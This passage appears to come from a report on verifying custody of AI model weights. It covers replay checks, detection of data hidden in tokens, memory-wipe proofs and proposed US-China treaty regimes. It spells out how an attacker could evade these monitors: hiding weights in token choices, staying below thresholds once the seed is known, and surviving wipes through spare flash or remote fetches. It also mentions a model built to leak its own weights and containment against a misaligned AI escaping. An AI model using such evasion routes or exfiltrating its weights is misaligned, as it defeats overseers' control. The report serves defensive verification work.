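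The tests covered four models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 questions from a public collection of real conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. The detector classified each token as safe, suspicious or dangerous, based on how well it fitted the seed and how highly the model had ranked it before any randomness was added.

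For the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the output's information capacity, or about 0.09 bits per token, so a theft would take about 200 times as long. Rinberg and colleagues expect most attacks to fall well short of this limit, though they think a carefully designed one could come close. The limit rose slightly with very long questions. They did not test a common way of speeding up models, in which a smaller model drafts text for the large one to check. Some versions of this method would leave more room for hidden data.

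The paper reports its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. The rate applies to each token, so at 0.01% about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm, while at 1% almost all of them would. Cankaya and colleagues use the 0.01% rate.

Even at that rate, a verifier that raised an alarm for each dangerous token would raise about seven false alarms, on average, in 70,000 honest tokens. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, because defenders don't know how a thief would spread the data across users and machines.

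### Adding up evidence across answers

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr proposed a way to combine the evidence while limiting false alarms, however long monitoring continues. The verifier checks whether each complete answer contains a mismatch, and whether the mismatch is too large for rounding to be a likely cause. It uses seven size thresholds because some mismatch appeared in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model.

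The verifier first measures how often honest answers cross each threshold, and sets a cautious upper estimate, *q*. It then keeps a running total for each threshold, starting at 1. After each answer, it updates the total:

new total = old total × [1 + λ(*A* − *q*)].

Here *A* is 1 if the answer crossed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. The number λ determines how strongly the answer affects the total, and the verifier sets it using only earlier answers. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5. An answer that crosses the threshold multiplies the total by 5.5, and one that doesn't halves it. If the machine is honest and crosses the threshold one time in ten, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the total doesn't tend to grow. If six answers in ten cross it, the total would typically pass 200 after about seven answers.

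The verifier raises an alarm when the average of the seven totals reaches 200. Ville's inequality guarantees that an honest machine has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of reaching that level, however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that the estimates of *q* are too low, so the total false-alarm risk is at most 1%.

They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each model, they used 250 honest answers for calibration and another 250 for testing. They then drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers from the test set, and did the same with answers that carried hidden data. None of the honest sequences set off an alarm, but a rule that raised an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classes as "dangerous" flagged at least 98% of them for every model.

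When the attacker didn't know the seed, the new method caught every attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can work out the verifier's expected output and keep its changes closer to the normal pattern of errors. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested such an attacker at three leak rates. The table shows each rate in bits per token and how many attacks the method caught within 250 answers.

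| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% caught at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The method did badly on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two mixture-of-experts models. Their honest answers contained more mismatches, including large ones, which made it easier for the attacker to hide leaked data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that the design of these models amplifies rounding errors, but they caution that four models are too few to be sure.

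When the method worked, it caught the attack very early. At the middle speed, it typically detected the attack on Qwen3-32B after 85 answers, by which time the attacker could have sent only about 120 bytes. If the verifier had checked one answer in a thousand, the loss would still have been only around 120 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of a two-terabyte checkpoint. But every answer in the attack sequences carried hidden data, and an attacker who hid data in only a few answers would be harder to catch.

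The failures are also less conclusive because the test was short. In 250 answers, the fastest attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B could have sent only about 270 bytes, though that is enough for eight 32-byte encryption keys. A longer test might have caught the attack, but only if it crossed a threshold more often than the verifier estimates an honest machine would. The verifier could lower that estimate somewhat by calibrating on more than the 125 answers used for this step.

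### From bits per token to days

Cankaya and colleagues applied Rinberg and colleagues' limit to a large cluster, rounding it up to 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the calculation is:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

That is 5 megabytes a second, enough to send one terabyte in about 2.3 days. Without replay, the same cluster could send 17 bits per token, or 6.8 gigabits a second, which would move the terabyte in about 20 minutes.

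| Hidden bits per token | Data rate | Time to leak one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (no check) | 6.8 gigabits per second | 20 minutes |
| 0.1 | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days |
| 0.02 | 8 megabits per second | 12 days |
| 0.001 | 400 kilobits per second | 231 days |

Rinberg and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which replay extends the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. They assume a site that sends out about a terabyte of data a day, far less than the 200,000-chip cluster sends. Replay multiplies the time a leak takes, so the total still depends on how much data the site normally sends. For the theft to take a year at the larger cluster, the limit would have to fall to about 0.0006 bits per token.

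The 2.3-day figure is a worst case, which assumes that every chip is busy, the attacker controls every answer, and someone outside collects them all. An ordinary thief would have trouble collecting them, because most answers go to other people. A thief whose accounts received 1% of the traffic would need about 230 days. But a host that wanted to get around an agreement could record all the traffic leaving its own site.

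Other assumptions make the estimate less conservative. Rinberg and colleagues measured the limit using ordinary questions, but an attacker might find questions that leave more room for hidden data. The attacker could also compress the model. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a two-terabyte checkpoint to 500 gigabytes, which the attacker could extract in a little over a day.

Keeping the seed from whoever receives the answers would help limit leaks. If about 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow only one, Rinberg and colleagues' analysis gives a limit of roughly 0.02 bits per token, provided the attacker also has little time to search for favorable answers. They call this much simplified, since an attacker might be able to find questions with more positions that allow two tokens.

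### Exact replay

If the verifier's machine always gave exactly the same answer as the host's, the verifier could reject any mismatch. Only one token would be acceptable at each position, so a checked answer couldn't carry hidden data in its choice of tokens.

Exact replay is already possible under fixed conditions. Karvonen and colleagues describe software that removes much of the variation by calculating in the same order no matter how many requests a machine is handling. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has released such software for its V4 model, reportedly with little loss of speed. This suggests exact replay can work for large commercial models as well as in laboratory demonstrations.

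The host would have to record which requests its machines processed together, which software they used and how they divided the work. The verifier would need either identical chips or a program that reproduces the chips' rounding exactly. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where companies use several types of chip and their own software.

Cankaya and colleagues also suggest removing the effect of rounding before an answer leaves. The chips would send about 50 leading candidates for each token to a device at the gateway, which would add a little random noise and make the final choice. They estimate this would add less than 0.02% to the time per token. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a simpler option, in which the software could choose between almost tied tokens by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

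With exact replay, the verifier could detect a large theft by checking very few answers. At 17 bits per token, a terabyte of hidden data would fill about 940 million answers of 500 tokens each. If the verifier checked one answer in 100 million at random, it would expect to check about nine of these, with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing them all. A thief could instead try to leak data through timing or faked failures, but these methods are much slower. A small secret could still slip through in an answer that nobody checked.

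### When the host is the suspect

Anthropic has started using a form of this check. According to its *Previous goals*, the company originally wanted a way to trace answers to a specific set of weights, in case sophisticated attackers secretly modified a model after training. By October 2026 it had built a prototype that runs on the systems serving its users. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored all three replay studies.

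The studies assume that the company is defending its weights against an intruder. A rival government would be checking the company itself, or the state behind it, and several of the assumptions would then need outside support:

- **The log must be complete.** Taps and hashes could provide this if no other path leads out of the building.
- **The host must not choose the seeds.** If it can try many seeds and keep the ones it likes, it can influence the answers without causing any mismatch. The host and verifier would have to generate the seeds together.
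- **Calibration must take place on honest machines.** A host that made its machines less consistent during calibration would give itself more room to cheat later. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also require the same kinds of questions, chips and software afterwards, so the verifier would have to recalibrate after major changes.
- **The model itself must not leak.** Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme offers no defense against a model whose intended behavior is to reveal its own weights. An intruder may find that hard to arrange, but the host trains the model.

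The trusted machine has to hold the weights, like the computers in Cankaya's guarded room, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest letting almost nothing leave it except the result of each check.

If these conditions hold, a rival can calculate the most that could have leaked through the answers since monitoring began by multiplying the number of tokens by the limit per token. At 0.1 bits per token, a site with 1,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would need about two and a half years to leak two terabytes. If the host ran the same model at 200 such sites, the rival would have to add up their totals, and the time would fall to less than five days. Once the total reached the size of the compressed weights, the host could no longer use this evidence to claim that a complete set had not left. A host could therefore make a stronger claim by running its most sensitive model at a small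 site.

The limit doesn't cover copies made before monitoring began, so it can't support a uniqueness claim about an older model.

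## Memory wipes to rule out undeclared copies on a machine

Network taps record what enters and leaves a cluster, but not what stays inside it. A host could keep an undeclared model on a server for months without sending any of it through a monitored cable. Inspectors would learn little from a list of the server's files, because the host's own software produces the list.

A proof of secure erasure could be used to check for undeclared copies of a model on a machine. The host overwrites all of the machine's memory with random data that the verifier has chosen. The verifier then requests randomly selected pieces of the data and sets a deadline for each answer. If the data fill the memory, the machine has no room for anything else. The data must be random because the host could compress ordinary text and keep part of a model in the space it saved.

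Computer scientists introduced the method in 2010 to clear malicious software from cheap internet-connected devices, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025). The paper reports tests of seven versions on three small devices, with a laptop about a meter away as the verifier. The tests erased at most 8 kilobytes, which took between 1 and 30 seconds depending on the version. A two-terabyte checkpoint is 250 million times larger. The tests measured speed and did not include attempts to cheat.

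### How many pieces to ask for

Suppose a server has 20 terabytes of memory and disk space, and the host wants to keep a two-terabyte checkpoint on it. The host has to delete a tenth of the random data to make room. Each question then has a 10% chance of being about deleted data, so the host has only about a 0.06% chance of answering 71 questions correctly.

Gil-Pons and colleagues used 71 questions for the three versions with the strongest mathematical proofs. In their 8-kilobyte test, that number guarantees that the device has erased at least 90% of the memory, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. Guaranteeing 99% would take hundreds of questions.

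Small amounts of hidden data are much harder to detect. If the host kept only a 32-byte encryption key on the 20-terabyte server, each question would have a 1 in 625 billion chance of landing on the missing piece. A wipe can therefore support a claim that a machine no longer holds a large file of weights, but not that it no longer holds a key.

### Why the answers need a deadline

A host could delete some of the random data and fetch it from another machine when the verifier asks for it. Designers of early versions prevented this by isolating the device, for example with radio jamming or a metal cage. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) shows that isolation is unnecessary if any helper is farther from the verifier than the device is. The verifier times every answer and rejects those that arrive too late to have come from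 the device's own memory.

In a data center, the helper may be in the next rack. Cankaya estimates that a server can read its working memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds and fetch data from another server in about 1,000 to 2,000. Reading from even a very fast solid-state drive takes about 3,000. Delays in the server's network card vary by only tens to a few hundred nanoseconds, so a fetch from elsewhere should stand out if the software is well tuned and the timing device sits at the server's network connection. The host can't fetch the data early because it doesn't know which piece the verifier will ask for.

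The timing device has to belong to the verifier, and Cankaya suggests adapting the network taps for this. One device per server would be expensive. Sharing a device among a group of servers would be cheaper, but it might not be able to tell their memories apart and could then show only that the group as a whole was full.

Inspectors also have to wipe all the connected machines at the same time. If they wiped them one by one, the host could keep moving the weights to a machine they had already wiped or not yet reached.

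### Amodo Design's experiments

Amodo Design, the engineering firm that tested hashing for network taps, has tried memory wipes on larger hardware. samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes* that the firm began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card. The firm wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's 2 gigabytes of memory, along with an attached solid-state drive.

The most complicated part was managing which memory the program could safely erase. An operating system normally controls where a program's data is stored, and may move some to disk when memory runs short. Amodo built its wiping program into the core of a stripped-down operating system so the program could write to memory directly. When the engineers got the boundaries of the safe area wrong, the computer crashed or the operating system shut the program down.

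Larger machines need far more random data. A rack of AI chips can have about 500 terabytes of memory and disk space, which would take two to three hours to fill through a 400-gigabit link. Amodo therefore used a method from Bursuc and colleagues in which the verifier sends only a short seed and the machine computes the rest. But a host could then discard some of the data and recompute it when asked, so each piece depends on earlier ones:

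*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*pₖ*)).

Here *L*(*n*) is piece number *n*, *H* is a hash function, and *p*₁ to *pₖ* are the numbers of the earlier pieces used to compute piece *n*. The machine keeps only pieces that would take a long time to recompute and discards the others along the way.

This takes a lot of extra computation. To fill about 140 gigabytes with 4.4 billion pieces, a machine would have to compute 9.1 trillion pieces. That would take more than 60 hours at the 40.9 million hashes a second that Amodo measured on a server processor.

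Amodo reduced the time by splitting the memory into chunks and filling many of them in parallel. Smaller chunks need less extra work, but they also make a missing piece quicker to recompute. samdorey assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the processor can compute 40,900 hashes, and chose a chunk size at which recomputing a missing piece takes at least 65,536 hashes. With these settings, Amodo estimates that wiping the memory of one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, a figure scaled up from tests on an NVIDIA H200 and an AMD processor. Amodo had to correct its first published times because they did not account for part of the security requirement.

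The safety margin is thin, because a host that secretly installed a chip just over 1.6 times as fast at this task could recompute a missing piece before the deadline. By Cankaya's figures, a host could also fetch data from another server at least 500 times within the one-millisecond deadline. Amodo's settings would therefore stop a host without such a chip from recomputing the data, but not from fetching it from another server. To prevent fetching, inspectors would have to shorten the deadline to around a microsecond, disconnect the machine, or simultaneously fill every machine it could reach.

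The disk results were the most disappointing. Amodo's one-terabyte drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged about 170 megabytes a second. Filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of disk space in a GB200 system could take more than a day. Amodo plans to study writing to several drives in parallel and wiping only part of a system at a time.

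### Places where data could survive

The wiping program has to stay in memory while it runs, so no machine can overwrite everything. samdorey expects the unwiped part to be less than about a gigabyte. That is too small for a large model, but 2,000 machines that each kept back a gigabyte could together hold a two-terabyte checkpoint. If the host compressed the weights to 4 bits each, 500 machines would be enough.

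A host could also hide a copy in a solid-state drive's spare flash memory. The drive keeps this memory to replace worn blocks and doesn't make it available to the computer, so writing to every available address may leave old data there. Connolly, a writer for the data-erasure company Blancco, describes an industry standard whose "Clear" method similarly covers only a drive's addressable areas. If a server with 15 terabytes of disk space had another 7% in reserve, that space could hold two copies of a checkpoint compressed to 500 gigabytes. A host would probably have to alter the drive's built-in software to use it, but a state could easily do that.

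Inspectors could avoid the problem by removing the drives before the wipe, which would also save the many hours needed to fill them. They would still have to deal with network switches and other equipment that has its own memory. They would also have to open the machines to check how much memory each one has, since a host could add a module and set the machine to report the original amount.

The timing test is unproven in a data center. Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a timing device on the network distinguished one server's memory from another's. Researchers have not yet measured response times from different points in a cluster or had experts try to beat the test. Amodo's post gives no timings for the questioning stage on its larger hardware.

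### An empty machine and a deleted model

Even a perfect wipe shows only that one machine was empty at one moment. A government might overstate this result by saying that it has deleted the model or that no copy survives.

The wipe provides no evidence about what the machine held before, since a machine that had been empty all along would give the same responses. If the verifier hashed the weights on the machine just before the wipe, it would know that this copy was gone. But a host with another copy, such as one on a drive in a safe, could reload the model an hour later. The host has deleted the weights only if it has no copy anywhere, which is as hard to verify as a uniqueness claim.

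Wipes are more useful for interrupting secret work. samdorey proposes combining them with taps and replay to check that a host has declared everything its cluster does. A secret training run has to keep its weights from one day to the next. If inspectors wiped the whole cluster without warning, the host would have to start again, unless it had sent a copy out through the monitored cables or hidden one in the building. A weekly 43-minute wipe would take up about 0.4% of the cluster's time, or 14% if it included the disks and took a full day.

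### Why cryptographers can certify deletion of quantum data

Cryptographers can prove deletion for one kind of data, which is data encrypted in quantum states. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare the problem to lending someone a locked safe. If the borrower returns the safe without ever having had the key, the owner knows that the borrower can no longer read its contents. Returning an ordinary encrypted file doesn't prove deletion, because the borrower may have kept an identical copy.

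Quantum data behave more like the safe. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can store a 0 or a 1 in either of two ways. Reading it in the matching way gives the stored value, while using the other way gives a random result and destroys the value. Physics also prevents anyone from copying an unknown qubit before reading it.

In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender stores random bits in a row of qubits, some in the first way and the rest in the second, and keeps secret which are which. The bits stored in the first way scramble the message. To delete the message, the recipient reads every qubit in the second way and sends back the results. The sender checks the results for the qubits that were stored in the second way. If these are correct, the recipient has almost certainly destroyed the bits needed to unscramble the message, and could not read it even with the key.

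A recipient who secretly read every qubit in the first way would keep those bits but have to guess the results the sender checks. With 100 such qubits, the chance of guessing them all correctly is about 1 in 10³⁰.

In *Proofs of No Intrusion*, Goyal and Raizes (2025) describe how a quantum server can repeatedly prove to a customer with an ordinary computer that nobody has stolen usable information about the customer's data, without destroying the data. This is close to the proof needed to claim that no other copy exists. They write that such a test is impossible with ordinary data because "a perfect copy leaves no evidence."

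The quantum methods work only if the party storing the data cannot read it. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the recipient must not get the key until after proving deletion. Someone who had the key earlier could read the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a valid proof. An AI host is in that position because it needs readable weights to run the model.

The amount of data is a further obstacle. Earlier schemes that met the usual security standard without extra assumptions needed many qubits per bit. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that needs close to one qubit per bit for long messages. A two-terabyte checkpoint would still need about 16 trillion qubits, far more than any existing quantum memory can hold. To run the model on today's AI chips, the host would also have to convert the weights back into ordinary numbers,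 which it could then copy as easily as any other file.

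## Two proposed international regimes for guarded AI sites

Seals, taps and memory wipes each cover one part of a site. An agreement must also specify who sends the inspectors, which buildings they may enter and what happens when they find something. Two groups have proposed such terms for a deal between the United States and China.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty of 15 articles. They want states to halt progress, for decades if necessary, toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. The other design is in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is a year-by-year scenario of Plan A, the group's name for what it thinks governments should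 do. In the scenario, the two powers slow AI development without stopping it, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

Both designs start by gathering AI chips into known buildings. They differ more in what they do about weights.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
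| What goes into guarded sites | Every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips | Nearly all AI chips |
| What inspectors watch | The chips, with tamper-proof cameras and sensors for power, heat and network traffic | Network traffic, the monitoring equipment, and people at the door |
| Who is on site | The owner's staff and resident inspectors | The company's staff and the other side's auditors |
| Who sees the records | The US and Chinese governments, in full | Both governments; much of the research is public |
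| What they verify | Where chips are and what they do | The same, with some containment of new weights |

### Chips in declared sites

The draft treaty covers any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find all such clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register of them, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need approval and have to give 14 days' notice so that inspectors could watch. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Most of these measures are standard in nuclear material accountancy.

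The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise, since a lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. At an optimistic but realistic rate, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² operations, where a training run would need approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the treaty would ban it. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100.

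Owners would keep their chips, and a large data center could stay where it was if it could accommodate the monitoring equipment and tamper-evident fittings. Inspectors would be on site continuously. The treaty's monitoring body could rerun declared work and slow the links between chips. If it could not verify what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Once engineers had developed the controls, the treaty's executive council could shut chips down remotely.

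The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for monitoring only a site's exits. It let inspectors stay outside former missile plants for up to 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying departing vehicles without entering the plants. Scher and colleagues think monitoring from outside would not be enough for a data center. Its power use and heat give some clues, but inspectors would probably have to go inside to rule out forbidden training.

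They make an exception for military and intelligence sites, which could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. This may be the only way to get the agencies that run them to agree, but it gives foreign visitors less access to the sites a rival would suspect most.

The voting rules are a more serious weakness. The executive council, made up at first of the United States and China, would decide everything by consensus. A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place the host had not declared. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could make up to 20 such visits per country each year. But the council would have to approve each visit, so either country could block inspections of its own sites. Either could also prevent the council from shutting down its own chips.

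The regime is therefore strict for every country except the two that most need to check each other. Under the draft, those two would rely heavily on their own spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, to whom other states would offer asylum. Scher and colleagues also mention mutual kill switches that would let either side permanently disable the other's clusters, but left them out of the draft.

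### Weights under the draft treaty

As of mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the weights of many were already public. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using these public models. They instead propose limiting how much anyone can improve them, by banning further training of more than 10²³ operations on any model that predates the treaty.

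That limit would be hard to enforce on small clusters. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could own without inspection, would perform 10²³ operations in about 73 days. They would have too little memory to train the largest models in the ordinary way, but enough to train smaller ones.

For new models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, on site. The host would show the monitoring body all its training code and data, but inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. The body could still ask for checkpoints of the model, including the finished one, so the treaty would allow a complete set of weights to leave the host's custody.

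It is unclear where those weights would go next. Under one article, the monitoring body has to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering it. Under another, no state gets access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to decide which rule prevails. A leak would do limited damage, since the treaty allows only fairly small new models, but the draft provides for verifying custody of chips and not of weights. It tries to ensure that nobody uses the chips to make weights valuable enough to steal.

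### Plan A's licensed sites

In Plan A, the two governments order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both take part in the auditing. They look for existing chips by examining the power use of large data centers and the sales records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips. The chips then go to licensed data centers that the scenario calls "whitesites", where the other side's auditors can check that the monitoring equipment is working and that nobody has tampered with it.

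According to Alexander, the project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips, though its range is wide. At the optimistic end, only 0.1% of the world's computing power would escape monitoring.

The plan's verification supplement mostly covers how to prove that a site is running finished models and not training new ones. Racks in an AI cluster usually have two networks, a very fast one that carries intermediate results during training and a slower one for questions and answers. The supplement proposes physically removing the fast one, since companies can probably reorganize their systems to answer questions without it. Network taps and replay would then check that each rack had run approved code and one of an approved set of models. Memory wipes would erase anything a secret training run had built up, and the racks would then reload approved weights. One version keeps all solid-state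 drives outside the racks, which would avoid the slow disk wipes that Amodo Design ran into.

A training method that needs little communication could get around the missing network. Each rack would train its own copy of a model and occasionally exchange compressed updates with the others. Researchers have trained a 72-billion-weight model in roughly this way, but with about 20 copies, while a large data center might need thousands. Removing the network is a useful obstacle, but nobody knows how much slower it would be to train a leading model with this method.

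Plan A also includes something closer to custody of weights. In the early 2030s, the two powers let companies train more capable models, but only inside monitored data centers. Links out of the sites are so slow that stealing the weights over the network would take decades, according to Alexander, and people going in and out are searched for drives. These measures are meant to keep a misaligned AI from escaping, but they would also hinder a thief. Because the models would be trained inside the sites, containment could begin before the weights existed, which a uniqueness claim requires.

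The "decades" depend on more than slow links, though. For a two-terabyte checkpoint to take 20 years to leak, the site could send out no more than about 3 kilobytes a second. A single chip producing 2,000 tokens a second sends out more text than that. A site that serves users therefore needs replay to catch data hidden in the answers. At the limit of 0.1 bits per token found in tests, the leak would take at least 20 years only if the site had about 130 chips or fewer. Exact replay could lower that limit much further. A site used only for research could also send out much less, but under the plan, businesses around the world are expected to use these models.

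It also matters to a rival who does the searching, because the host's own guards could let through anyone the host chose. The other side's auditors, or guards from both countries working together, would have to be present for every shift, both at the original site and at any other site to which a company copied the weights.

### Whether the equipment could be ready in one or two years

Alexander writes that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that verifying rules on data centers looked possible "within a few years" if governments made a serious effort. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for on-chip controls that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

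The gap exists partly because the groups want to build different things. Plan A relies mainly on devices outside the chips, which avoids redesigning the chips or waiting for factories to produce new ones. Engineers working on those devices seem to be converging on a design. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley where participants mostly agreed on a first version. The host would declare its work, and the verifier would check it with retrofitted devices and a small computing cluster that can send out very little data.

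Even with an agreed design, a working system would be some way off. Amodo Design's review of 17 engineering workstreams, which Lucid Computing cites, found gaps in tap installation, physical security and red-team tests of replay. Work in these areas would show whether the equipment functions in a building whose owner wants it to fail. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo adds that it needs companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

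A convincing prototype within two years seems plausible. It would probably take longer to have hostile experts try to break the equipment and then install it in every large data center in two countries. The draft treaty's cruder fallback is to switch chips off, which inspectors can confirm with almost no new technology. This would be very expensive for the owners, but a government frightened enough to sign the treaty might accept it for a while.

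### What the untraced chips could do with stolen weights

Both designs focus mainly on chips, on the assumption that a stray copy of the weights is of little use without chips to run it. Plan A's figures can be used to roughly test this assumption.

The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, each with the computing power of one H100. If 1.5% were missing, that would be 3 million. The scenario's hidden project has about 500,000. The example here uses that smaller number and assumes that the project has stolen a model with a trillion weights.

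Producing one token takes about 2 trillion operations, or two per weight. An H100 can do nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second, so at 40% efficiency it would produce about 200 tokens a second. The whole project would produce 100 million tokens a second, enough to run 2 million copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. If the model were a mixture-of-experts model that used a tenth of its weights for each token, the project could run 20 million copies. Memory limits would reduce these numbers, perhaps by a lot, but even 200,000 copies of a leading model working around the clock on cyberattacks or AI research would be a serious matter.

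The AI Futures Project would answer that the rest of the world has 400 times as many chips. A hidden project that can run 2 million copies looks much less threatening to governments that can run 800 million, provided that theirs are at least as capable and are working on defense. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculated that a cheating state would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. That estimate depends mainly on the hidden project's shortage of chips, but also on how many new methods leak to it. A stolen model would presumably shorten the time by helping with the research.

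Scher and colleagues are less reassured by percentages, arguing that the danger comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion". This seems right for anything that is easier to attack with than to defend against, such as a biological weapon. The proportion matters more in an economic or military race, where each side's AI systems compete with the other's.

Small clusters are a problem too. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for a two-terabyte checkpoint but enough for one compressed to 500 gigabytes. Under the draft treaty, someone could therefore run a stolen frontier model on a legal cluster that inspectors would never visit. The cluster could run only a few dozen copies at the speed assumed above, or a few hundred for a mixture-of-experts model. This would matter little to the balance of power between states, but it could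 be enough for a criminal group.

### Training from scratch instead of stealing

A hidden project might not need to steal anything. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how long larger clusters would take to reach that total at the per-chip rate Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s. The last column gives their view of how easily states could find a site of each size.

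| H100s at one site | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 4 months | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 32 years | Becoming difficult |

With 500,000 chips in one place, the run would take two to three days. A secret project would probably have to spread the chips out, which would slow training considerably, but the project would have months to finish the run.

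These times cover a single successful run by people who already know how to do it. Companies also spend computing power on experiments, and Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though he wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. With 500,000 chips, a project with good methods could soon do without stolen weights, but one with poor methods would gain a great deal from them, since it would get the benefit of methods it did not know.

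So controlling chips makes stray weights matter less only while there are far fewer hidden chips than the best methods require. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a four-month run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. Inspectors might well miss a site that size.

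Chip wear would slightly limit a hidden project. One critic of Plan A believes most chips fail after about five years of use, and the project could not replace them if inspectors were watching every factory. Its stock would shrink, but if its methods improved threefold each year, the gains would far outweigh the lost chips.

### Restricting research, or publishing it

This is why both groups want to slow research as well as control hardware. Scher and colleagues propose banning work that makes general AI systems cheaper to train or more capable, interviewing researchers, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them.

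Plan A has governments slow the search for better methods and rely mainly on adding chips, which are easier to count. It also requires companies to publish their methods, partly because a company has less reason to look for an advantage it can't keep. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one reader objected that people could use the published methods to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Another reported that a project member had conceded on a podcast that transparency would not slow research enough and that most of the slowdown had to come from regulation. That concession does not address the objection about open-weight models, which anyone could improve with a few unmonitored chips and a good enough method.

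Another participant in the discussion considered a stricter scheme in which China and the United States would place officials in each other's laboratories. If researchers then discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it, and each could use it in secret. The draft treaty's auditors could spread such a discovery in the same way.

### Inspectors as spies

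Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting foreign inspectors near a company's best model creates an espionage risk. Their safeguards include supervised access to data, access logs and a ban on taking storage devices away. For challenge inspections, both the host and the requesting state would have to approve the team. These rules protect weights fairly well, because two terabytes is too much to memorize, but they do much less to protect ideas about how to train a model. Such an idea might fit on one page, and an inspector who has read all the training code could remember it.

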